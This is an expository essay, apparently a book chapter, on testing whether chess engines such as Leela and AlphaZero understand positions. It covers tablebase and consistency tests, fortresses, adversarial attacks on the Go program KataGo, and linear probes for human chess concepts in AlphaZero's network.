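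Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, reported in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that Leela outclassed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame but then gave away pieces for nothing in winning endgames. It played well again only when it was close to the limit set by the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela evidently could win those endgames. Near the limit, further delay would have turned the win into a draw, so the direct moves had a higher value.

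Leela's users disagreed about whether this was a fault. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread on the project's mailing list, glbchess64 argued that Leela gives up pieces when its predicted result stays the same, and that ratings depend on points, not material. Dietrich Kappe, who trained special endgame networks for Leela, called the results quite good and the games ugly. Warren D. Smith pointed to a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen in an apparently drawn position. This would not change the result against perfect play, but keeping the queen would have given Leela chances to win against a fallible opponent.

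Some of Leela's sacrifices resulted from its limited tablebase support, though a spectator could easily have taken them for deep endgame knowledge. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version that could look up whether certain endgames were won, but not how far away the win was. With seven pieces left and a 99 per cent chance of winning, Leela might give up material to reach a six-piece endgame that the tablebase listed as won, because it counted the listing as a 100 per cent chance. It then had to find the win by itself, and sometimes it drew or lost.

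In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a third kind of output, the moves left head, which predicts the remaining length of the game. Haque (2021) specifies that it counts plies, or moves by one side. The developers hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce what they called "shuffling". Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a maximum bonus of 0.03 for a shorter win, which applies only when the evaluation is beyond 0.80 in either direction. The bonus acts as a tie-breaker and does not improve the network's evaluation of who is winning. Tests of positional judgement should therefore avoid positions that the engine already evaluates as won, because a strange move there may barely change the expected result.

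### Comparing the choice with the value

The Ruy Lopez comparison suggests a test for any unusual move. A tester gives the position to several independently trained networks, records which move each one chooses, and measures the difference in value between the unusual move and the best alternative. Since each network may be biased toward the moves it usually plays, the tester should average the values from long searches by all of them. Playing out games from both moves would be a useful check.

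| | Small difference in value | Large difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs choose different moves** | The choice is probably arbitrary | At least one run has misjudged the position |
| **Runs choose the same move** | The move has a slight real advantage, or the shared design favours it | The move is probably better, unless the runs share an error |

If opening theory is right about the Ruy Lopez, the choice between 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 is arbitrary. If one move had been much stronger, two of the networks would have been choosing the worse one, and a tester could have looked for what their evaluations had left out.

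Agreement between runs is harder to interpret when the preferred move is barely better. Self-play can amplify a difference of 0.02 into a strong preference, so every run might favor the same move because of a tiny advantage. The runs also share a network design and training settings, any of which could bias the choice. The low probability of 3...Bc5 in all four runs suggests that the random seed wasn't responsible, but it doesn't show that the move is bad, because a slight disadvantage would be enough to produce the same result.

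Four runs are also very few. If two of the four choose a move, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all runs that would choose it is about 7 to 93 per cent. If all four agree, about half of future runs could still choose differently under a one-sided bound. Getting that figure below 10 per cent would take 29 runs that all agree. That many runs would take a lot of computing time. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) needed about a week for a full-scale experiment with a variant of AlphaZero, and most of a day for a smaller version that played noticeably worse.

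Even if 29 runs agree, they could all be wrong. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions that mislead chess engines, and their smaller AlphaZero solved under 4 per cent of them with a million simulations per position. After they trained the network on self-play games that started from those positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. The network was able to learn these positions, but ordinary self-play had probably never led to anything like them. A new random seed would not fix this, since the new run would still learn from games that begin at the normal starting position. Runs also have much in common besides their moves. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for human chess concepts gave similar results in a second training run.

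### Ten styles of play in one network

Zahavy and colleagues also made players differ on purpose. Their system trains ten players within a single network, and an extra input tells the network which player's moves to produce. Player 0 learns only from the results of games. For the other nine, the reward combines the result, *r*ₑ, with a reward for playing differently, *r*_d:

*r* = (1 − *λ*) *r*_d + *λ* *r*ₑ

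The number *λ* sets how much the result counts. To calculate *r*_d, the system records where each player's pieces usually stand and whether the player can still castle. It then finds the teammate *j* whose average, *ψ*ⱼ, is closest to the player's own average, *ψ*ᵢ:

*r*_d = (1 − (‖*ψ*ᵢ − *ψ*ⱼ‖ / ℓ₀)³) · *φ* · (*ψ*ᵢ − *ψ*ⱼ)

Here *φ* describes the board after the move. The product *φ* · (*ψ*ᵢ − *ψ*ⱼ) is high for positions typical of this player and unusual for its teammate. The first bracket is positive when the two players are closer than the chosen distance ℓ₀, zero at that distance, and negative beyond it. A player therefore gains from being different only until the distance reaches ℓ₀, after which it does best by concentrating on winning.

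The players developed recognisable habits. Player 5 liked to advance its g-pawn one square and put a bishop behind it. Player 3 castled late and occasionally castled queenside, which most of the others rarely did. In 3,233 standard opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each search had 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65. Longer searches may have removed some slightly worse choices, which would mean those choices were never fully arbitrary. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety than middling play, or that the players' differences may have been fitted to the search length used in training.

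The team then played an ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions that Sadler had chosen to give one side a strong advantage and so reduce draws. Player 0, the team's strongest member overall, scored 54.25 per cent, a lead of about 30 points on the Elo rating scale. It was not the best player in any single opening, and when the experimenters chose a player for each opening, based on results in other games from that opening, the score rose to 57.18 per cent, a lead of about 50 Elo points.

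Choosing a player by opening gained about three percentage points, so the differences in style mattered, but not very much. In one line of the French Defence, all ten players did about equally well. Most of the team were stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, which had the same training budget, so the engine could take on quite different habits without becoming weak. A recognisable style is therefore poor evidence of superior understanding. The games used only 400 simulations a move and started from lopsided positions, so the gain might be different in normal match play.

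The differences between the players also helped them solve some puzzles. On a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts had collected because engines found them hard, choosing among the ten players' answers raised the share solved by about 9 percentage points over player 0 alone, with 100 million simulations per position. On the other four sets, the gains were below two points, except for one slight loss within the margin of error. Scores were higher still when a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten players solved it, but ten attempts will naturally succeed more often than one. To check for this, Zahavy and colleagues ran player 0 repeatedly with different random seeds. Teams of different players still solved more puzzles than the same number of attempts by player 0.

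Zahavy and colleagues also pooled the answers of three ordinary AlphaZero networks trained from different seeds, and the scores improved on all five puzzle sets. In some disagreements between runs, therefore, one run must be right and another wrong, unlike in the choice in the Ruy Lopez. There were still many puzzles that no player on the diversified team solved.

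## Engines tested on mirrored boards, solved endgames and fortresses

Comparing training runs exposes an error only if at least one run avoids it. Checking a network against a stronger engine has a similar weakness, because the stronger engine can be wrong too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes such a case from a test of language models on chess positions. Two of the six models scored one position as a forced checkmate for Black. Stockfish's quick search put White only about six pawns behind, so the two scores looked greatly exaggerated until a deeper search found a forced mate.

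Some tests can check an engine's judgment without a stronger engine. Exhaustive calculation has settled the right answer for positions with few pieces. In other tests, nobody knows the right answer, but the rules of chess guarantee that it is the same for two positions, so an engine that rates them differently must be wrong about at least one.

### Pairs of positions with the same value

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr built four tests of this kind for Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Pawns move in one direction and castling needs a king and rook on their home squares, but the other rules of chess don't depend on the board's orientation. A position with no pawns and no castling should therefore keep its value when the tester rotates or reflects the board. In any position, White and Black can also swap set-ups without changing the chances of the player to move.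 A forced move, meaning the only legal one, can't change the value either. The value should also stay almost the same after the engine's recommended move, since the evaluation before the move already assumes good play.

The tests that rotated or reflected the board used 200,000 randomly generated eight-piece positions. The other three tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes, or positions, before each evaluation. A gap of 0.5 between two evaluations equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

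| Test | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large gaps were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After that move, the estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

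The failures on rotated boards are the clearest sign in the four tests that Leela's evaluation depends partly on something irrelevant to a position's value. After a forced or recommended move, the search starts one move further on and may find a tactic it had missed, so some of the gaps in those tests come from calculation. Rotating the board doesn't move the search ahead in this way. Swapping the colours barely changes the input, because AlphaZero-type networks receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so Leela's good result there owes more to its design than to anything it learned. The rotation failures overstate the problem a little, because the positions were unlike normal chess and each was scored by its largest gap across seven transformations.

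More search helped a great deal. With a single node, which amounts to no search, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25, or over 12 percentage points of expected score, after 11.2 per cent of recommended moves. The figure fell to 0.2 per cent with 400 nodes and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. The result without search matters most for the question of intuition.

Random sampling also misses many failures. Fluri and colleagues used a program to evolve positions over 20 generations, favouring those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. With a 1,600-node search, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of these positions, compared with 0.05 per cent of random ones.

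Leela's failures at 1,600 nodes probably came from a superhuman player, even with so little search. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts a small Leela network with 1,500 nodes at a rating of around 3050, well above any human's. Stockfish also sometimes failed each of the four tests, but its failure rates can't be compared with Leela's because Stockfish reports a certain win much sooner.

### Endgames with a proven result

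Passing a consistency test doesn't make an evaluation correct, since an engine could misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way. Endgame tablebases give the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with the tablebases for three and four pieces, using every position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counted as correct, so the aimless moves Leela makes when far ahead didn't lower its score.

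These are the results for the stronger of two networks in the four-piece endgames. Each side also has a king.

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
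| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

Across all six endgames, the policy head alone made a mistake in about 1 in 430 positions, and the full engine in about 1 in 29,000. With three pieces on the board, the policy head made five mistakes and the full engine made none.

In many of these positions, several moves keep the result, so 99.8 per cent accuracy without search is weaker evidence of mastery than it seems. After only 60 updates from a random start, the policy head of the study's weaker network already chose a correct move in about 90 per cent of the four-piece positions. The fall in mistakes from about 10 per cent to 0.23 per cent is a better measure of what training added.

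The remaining mistakes clustered in rare positions. A queen normally beats a rook, and only 3.4 per cent of the queen-against-rook positions are draws. The policy head went wrong in 2 per cent of those draws but in only 0.15 per cent of the wins. Haque and colleagues also sorted won positions by how far away checkmate was, and drawn positions by how far away it was after the wrong move. The policy head did worse at distances with few positions. Search then removed every mistake at short distances but left some at long ones. These results suggest that the network's accuracy depends on how many similar positions it trained on. However, the study counted positions in the tablebase and didn't check how often they came up in Leela's training games.

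Search corrects the policy head only when the value head is right. In one queen ending, the policy head gave a drawing move a probability of 10.7 per cent and the winning move 9.7 per cent. The value head rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and after the drawing move at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move within a few simulations. In another position, the policy head narrowly preferred the winning pawn move, but the value head overrated a king move that only drew. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move, and the engine needed about 2,700 to return to the pawn move.

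*Impartial Games* (2022) reports similar splits in other positions. In one, Leela's policy head gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move, while the value head correctly rated a different pawn move as winning. In another, Leela searched more than a million nodes without finding a forced win that a traditional engine would find almost at once. Leela can also struggle with composed chess problems, such as one in *Chess AI* on which Stockfish did better.

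Results also vary between versions of Leela. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a later release on endgames with up to five pieces. Without search, it made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of winning positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones. It failed to keep the win in nearly 1 per cent of positions with a queen against a bare king, an endgame beginners learn to win. The earlier study had found no mistakes in that endgame, but the two studies probably used different networks. Stockfish's error rates were somewhat higher, at 1.47 and 1.67 per cent, but the comparison is weak because Stockfish has no policy head and the experimenters capped its rating at 2850, which makes it play below its strength.

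Sadmine and colleagues also looked at positions where the defender had one pawn left, since human players seldom miss a chance to capture it. When White had a rook against the pawn, the pawn was under attack in only 3.4 per cent of Leela's mistakes, compared with 29 per cent of the positions it played correctly. When White had a queen and a rook, the pawn was under attack in 51 per cent of the mistakes and 58 per cent of the correctly played positions, so an available capture did little to prevent mistakes there.

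### Positions where extra material is useless

Positions with four pieces leave little room for the judgement that a positional sacrifice requires. Fortresses come closer to requiring it. In a fortress, one side has more material, often much more, but can't make progress against correct defence. Steingrimsson lists the usual signs in *Formal definition of fortresses*, a thread on a computer chess forum. The stronger side has no useful pawn advance, any pawns it has are stuck, its king can't get in, and the defender always has a harmless move.

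An extra rook usually wins because the player can use it to make progress, such as by attacking a pawn or breaking into the enemy position. In a fortress, the player can't make progress with it. An evaluation that adds up advantages will therefore be badly wrong, while one that reflects whether any plan can succeed will be near a draw. Ordinary positions rarely show which kind of evaluation an engine makes, because the side with more advantages usually also has a plan that can succeed.

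Search does little to help an engine recognise a fortress. Every line in which the stronger side shuffles its pieces ends with that side still a rook up, and the draw under the 50-move rule may be a hundred half-moves away. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a forum discussion, gives a position in which Stockfish rates White as winning until that draw comes within range of its search. One explanation offered there is that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a series of test games, and code to detect fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The failure may therefore reflect the developers' priorities as much as the limits of what an engine could learn.

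An engine can misjudge a position and still play the right moves. A chess column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes a locked position in which engines rate White as lost but defend perfectly when they play White. A test that only checks whether the engine holds the draw would miss the error, so testers need to record the evaluation as well.

The physicist Roger Penrose made one such position famous. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Zahavy and colleagues included this position in their collection of 53 misleading positions, along with a second Penrose position, many variations on both, and other fortresses. In the original position, the value head of their smaller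 AlphaZero predicted a win for White, and the search then predicted a loss. Because White is far behind in material, the network wasn't simply counting pieces, but its evaluation also had little to do with the position.

After training on these positions, the network solved nearly all of them, but little of this ability carried over to positions unlike those in training. When the experimenters trained it on 36 positions chosen at random and tested it on the other 17, it got 15 right. It got only two right when the 17 test positions were all versions of the original Penrose position and none of them were in the training set. The network had learned to recognise particular locked structures, with almost no general grasp of why a locked structure is a draw. However, seventeen versions of one position are close to a single test case, and training on a wider variety of fortresses might have produced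 a better result.

In the variations, a web version of Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two, even though extra bishops on dark squares don't help Black. It was also correct when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but not when a fourth extra pawn was added. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines misjudge these positions once the material advantage passes some threshold.

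Newer Leela networks have done better in individual games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) presents a position from a tournament game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish. The paper's network is a transformer, which lets information pass directly between any two squares. In a single forward pass, it gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and estimated a 76 per cent chance of a draw and a 22 per cent chance of a loss. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three for over 100 moves, which normally means a win more than 99 per cent of the time.

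Leela has also given up its queen to reach a fortress. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world, had White and rated its position as practically won. On move 47 Leela sacrificed its queen and arranged its remaining pieces so that White's queen and rooks could not break in. Stockfish later gave up a rook to try to open the position, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. The queen sacrifice was positional, with a draw as its goal, but Leela was using search, so the game doesn't show how much of the idea came from the network alone.

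*Generalisation isn't actually that important* claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions. These cases contradict that claim as a general rule. But Monroe and Chalmers trained the network they praise and chose the position, and they had less reason to show a fortress that Leela failed to recognise. A fair test would use a fixed set of fortresses together with near-fortresses, where one small difference lets the attacker in. A network that had only learned to associate locked pawns with draws would mistake the near-fortresses for draws too. A few of the Penrose variations already work this way. In one, removing a black bishop lets White's king walk round to the other side of the board and win.

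The tablebase and consistency results come from networks that are at least three years old. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela is over 100 rating points stronger with a transformer than with an older network of similar size, and that it has since beaten Stockfish in several tournaments. Error rates have probably fallen, though greater average strength doesn't guarantee that the worst failures are gone. The clearest evidence on that point comes from the board game Go.

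### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), these opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, although human amateurs beat them easily.

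Go players capture stones by surrounding them, so a strong player has to judge which groups are safe. The attack works because KataGo rates a group that forms a ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although an amateur can see the danger. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

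Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from positions with rings | The original attack stopped working, but a new version won 56% of games, even with 65,536 visits per move |
| Repeated rounds | An attacker and KataGo took turns to train against each other, nine times | A new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, with under 5% of the defender's training computation |
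| A different network | A vision transformer replaced KataGo's usual design | Ring attacks still beat it |

The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one. People find the different ring shapes about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one shape often failed against another. After training on practice positions, KataGo was also vulnerable to a completely different attack, which won 91 per cent of games against a network from December 2023 at 512 visits per move.

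Because the weakness appears in several Go programs and persisted after the network design changed, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent who exploits its mistake, and independent training runs could all share it. The result shows that a program can be far stronger than any human and still lack a concept that amateurs learn quickly. Chess has no direct equivalent of a ring of stones, so the result doesn't show that Leela has a weakness this severe.

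### Human experts and unfamiliar positions

Human experts also fail outside familiar positions. Chase and Simon's master lost his advantage over weaker players on boards with randomly placed pieces. In endgames simple enough for tablebases to check, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that even the world's best players make errors at a rate that is far from negligible. People misjudge fortresses too. McShane recalls a 1970 junior game in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took it at once, when waiting would have won, and could never break through. We still credit strong players with understanding chess despite such mistakes, so a few absurd evaluations can't prove that Leela lacks it.

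How a player responds to correction is more revealing. A novice who hears about the ring attack once can defend against other versions of it, while KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to slight variations. AlphaZero's training on fortresses carried over just as poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the novice gets a verbal explanation, while the network gets only positions and results. Still, positional understanding here includes reliability in unfamiliar positions, and in these cases the networks learned something narrower than the idea a person would take from the same examples.

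Errors that are rare overall can also be more common among an engine's unusual moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine badly misjudges one position in a thousand, and that one in a hundred of its moves looks strange to grandmasters. If every misjudgement leads to a strange-looking move, a tenth of the strange moves come from errors. People who pick out an engine's most surprising moves for study therefore tend to pick out its mistakes too. Longer searches reduce this risk, as they did in the tests by Fluri and colleagues, so a strange move that the engine still prefers after a long search deserves more trust than one it chose instantly.

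## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

A tablebase or a long search can show that an engine's evaluation is correct, but not which features of the position the evaluation depends on. When grandmasters explain AlphaZero's sacrifices, they point to features such as a bishop shut in behind its own pawns or a king with no safe squares. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its network may not represent these features. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for 209 human chess concepts in the network's activations.

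### How the probes work

A concept here is any function *c* that assigns a number to a position *s*. The bishop pair, for instance, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, including the total and the separate scores that make it up. One of these scores, king safety, depends on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. They wrote the other 116 concepts themselves, many of them for specific patterns such as forks, pins and isolated pawns.

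One of these concepts is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. A short program labels each position 1 or 0. The researchers then run AlphaZero's network on the position and record the activations *h*(*s*) at one of its 20 layers, a list of 16,384 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*g*(*s*) = σ(**w** · *h*(*s*) + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

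For concepts with a range of values, the probe uses the sum itself and leaves out σ. Training adjusts only the probe's weights **w** and the constant *b*, so the network stays as it was. The aim is to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ (*g*(*s*) − *c*(*s*))² + *λ*(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|)

The first term is the average squared error over *N* training positions, up to 100,000 for each probe. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by *λ*. This penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. A probe that only adds up a few weighted activations can do little computation of its own, so it must rely on information the network has already computed.

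The researchers then test the probe on 30,000 new positions from human games. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − Σ (*c*(*s*) − *g*(*s*))² / Σ (*c*(*s*) − *c̄*)²

where *c̄* is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three positions have true values of 2, 0 and −2, and the probe predicts 1.5, 0.5 and −2. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so *r*² is about 0.94. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions contain the concept, and the score is twice the share of correct answers minus one. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

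A high score could have several causes, so the study included three controls. The first is a probe on the raw input. The input already contains everything about the position, but the network can rearrange this information so that a weighted sum can detect a concept. Each input number that describes the board records whether a certain piece stands on a certain square. Whether a rook attacks a queen depends on both pieces and the squares between them, and a weighted sum of separate squares can't combine these facts. If the probe fails on the input but succeeds at layer five, the network's computation has put the information into a form the probe can use.

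The second control is a probe on an untrained network, because representing a position as thousands of numbers can make a concept easier to read even when the network has learned nothing. The third control is a probe trained to predict random numbers. This probe scored zero at every layer, so the successful probes weren't just fitting noise.

### What the probes found

A probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score surprisingly well from AlphaZero's activations. After at least 64,000 training steps, it reached an *r*² above 0.75 from about the tenth layer. It did badly in the first 16,000 steps, and its accuracy levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts became predictable from around 32,000 steps, around the time AlphaZero adopted standard openings.

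Checks and queen captures became steadily more readable over the early layers. Each of the network's basic operations combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to detect an attack from across the board. Another concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move had to pass, grew more readable throughout the network. This suggests that a single forward pass takes account of at least some immediate replies.

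Most concepts became no easier to read after about the tenth layer. Some of Stockfish's scores, including those for threats and imbalance, became much harder to read after an early peak. The imbalance score compares the types of piece each side has and rewards, for example, a pair of bishops. The later layers may use these scores and then discard them, or store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

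Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers describes this as AlphaZero's evaluation of material first matching Stockfish's and then diverging from it. That may be right, but Stockfish's score includes adjustments for the position as well as piece values. A plain count of the material difference, using the usual piece values, became easier to read in deeper layers. So when AlphaZero is a bishop down, this is probably still easy to read near the network's output, and its sacrifices are unlikely to come from losing track of the material.

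The probes predicted some concepts poorly at every layer, especially those about pawns. One was a textbook measure of a bad bishop, the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop. Stockfish had such a bishop stuck behind its pawns after AlphaZero's sacrifice on g6. The network may still encode bad bishops despite the low score, because information about pawns may be spread over many activations, and the penalty on weights stops the probe from using them all.

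Nearly all of these results were similar in the second training run that the researchers probed, although AlphaZero's reply to the Ruy Lopez differed. The method also works on Leela. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) used linear classifiers to find concepts in Leela's activations, then used those concepts to generate written commentary.

### When a probe's errors are informative

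The probe for Stockfish's total score made a few very large errors. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05 per cent, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, Black's queen could be taken and the probe's prediction was much better for White than Stockfish's score.

These positions came from the middle of a queen exchange, when one side has captured a queen and the other is about to recapture, so a count of the pieces on the board is badly misleading. Stockfish 8's evaluation function could ignore this because its search kept going until such exchanges were over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through one, so its network needs to allow for the recapture. The probe's prediction was an error only in that it disagreed with Stockfish's formula, and it was probably a better judgement of the position.

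The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since the researchers found it in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. If the network accounts for a capture that is about to happen, it may not count the simplest sham sacrifice, where the piece comes back on the next move, as a loss of material. An evaluation that stays level after such a move is therefore not evidence of positional judgement.

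### Which concepts predict the evaluation

To see how the evaluation relates to these concepts, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts alone:

*v̂*(*s*) = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁(*s*) + … + *w*₆*c*₆(*s*) + *b*)

The six concepts are Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats, each divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies between positions. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of the value head. The fitted weights show how closely the evaluation follows each concept when the others stay the same.

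The researchers repeated the fit at different points in three training runs. At the start, no weight differed clearly from zero. The weights on material and space did after 2,000 steps, and those on king safety, threats and mobility did after 8,000, though these three rose substantially only from about 32,000. The weight on imbalance stayed small throughout. Doggers notes that the weight on material eventually levelled off and then fell, while those on king safety and mobility rose. In a separate fit using only the number of each type of piece, the piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

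These weights determine how much of one concept makes up for a loss in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that material has a weight of 0.6 and king safety 0.3. A player who gives up one standard deviation of material then needs to gain two of king safety to keep the evaluation unchanged. If king safety has a weight near zero, as it did early in training, no attack on the king can make up for a lost piece. So the value head could hardly have favoured a sacrifice for an attack until that weight had grown.

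But the weights are averages over many positions from human games, and a positional sacrifice usually depends on details that six numbers leave out. In the French Defence game, AlphaZero's king was safe in the middle of the board because the centre was blocked. A formula that penalises an uncastled king would get that position wrong, and changing the weight on king safety wouldn't fix it. It is also harder to tell how much each concept contributes because the concepts tend to vary together. For example, the side with more pieces usually has more mobility.

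### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik wrote a comparison of AlphaZero versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results, so they couldn't have influenced him. He thought the 64,000-step version differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in its understanding of king safety, and that the earlier version might underestimate the later one's long-term sacrifices. The weight on king safety in the value head rises over the same period. This agreement is some of the best evidence in the study that the measured concepts were related to how AlphaZero played.

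The 64,000-step version beat its predecessor with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, but it won only 8 games and lost 52 against the 128,000-step version. Kramnik thought the later version understood much better which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted the material that the earlier one sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material.

At 64,000 steps, AlphaZero was already making long-term sacrifices, but some of them were bad. Someone who had seen only its games against the 32,000-step version might have admired them all. AlphaZero first became willing to give up material for an attack, then kept getting better at judging when to do it.

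Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal, and the researchers had each pair of versions play 1,000 games from each set.

| Later version against earlier version | Sharp openings: won, drawn, lost | Quiet openings: won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | 82.3%, 13.6%, 4.1% | 76.6%, 22.2%, 1.2% |
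| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | 53.7%, 33.8%, 12.5% | 37.8%, 58.4%, 3.8% |

The later version gained slightly more Elo in sharp openings than in quiet ones, by 22 points in the first comparison and 29 in the second. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. If AlphaZero learned tactics first, the advantage in sharp openings should shrink later in training, but the experiment stopped at 128,000 steps. Quiet openings also lead to more draws between strong players, which can hide differences in understanding.

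### Stockfish's network and its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is useful for this kind of comparison because some of its versions contain both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tested version 14.1 on 100,000 positions. The best weighted sum of the hand-written evaluation's terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation.

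They also estimated how much each term contributes to explaining the two evaluations. Their method, Shapley values, measures how much a prediction improves when the term joins a set of other terms, and averages this over the possible sets. These are the six largest contributions to the hand-written evaluation:

| Term | Hand-written evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
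| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns (no enemy pawn can stop them) | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The full list of contributions to the network's evaluation adds up to about 0.75, a higher figure for the hand-written terms than the weighted sum gave. By either measure, these terms leave a good part of the evaluation unexplained.

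Material counts for less in the network than in the hand-written evaluation, so a sacrifice should on average lower the network's evaluation less. If material makes up more than half of a hand-written Stockfish evaluation, as in the table, a probe of AlphaZero can achieve most of the *r*² of 0.75 from material alone. Stockfish 8's formula differs from version 14.1's, and the test positions were different too, but the high score for the total evaluation is probably weaker evidence of positional knowledge than it looks.

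The hand-written formula for king safety contributes almost nothing to the network's evaluation. To check whether the network ignores king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the hand-written evaluation and the network's clearly favoured opposite sides. The hand-written one often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network's was more realistic. They conclude that the network has a better way to evaluate king safety. This conclusion is based on inspecting examples and needs a larger test, but it shows why a low score on a human formula is poor evidence that a network lacks the idea behind it.

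Stockfish's network also recognised forks and other threats without looking ahead, although it has no policy head to predict moves. McGrath and colleagues had suggested that learning to predict moves leads AlphaZero's network to take account of what happens next. Stockfish's network shows that a program can learn to recognise some threats from evaluations alone.

### Readable information that the network doesn't use

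*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The researchers probed the 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which plays without search, for six strategic concepts. One was the knight outpost, a safe forward square like the one Petrosian's knight reached. In early layers, the best probes were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 per cent.

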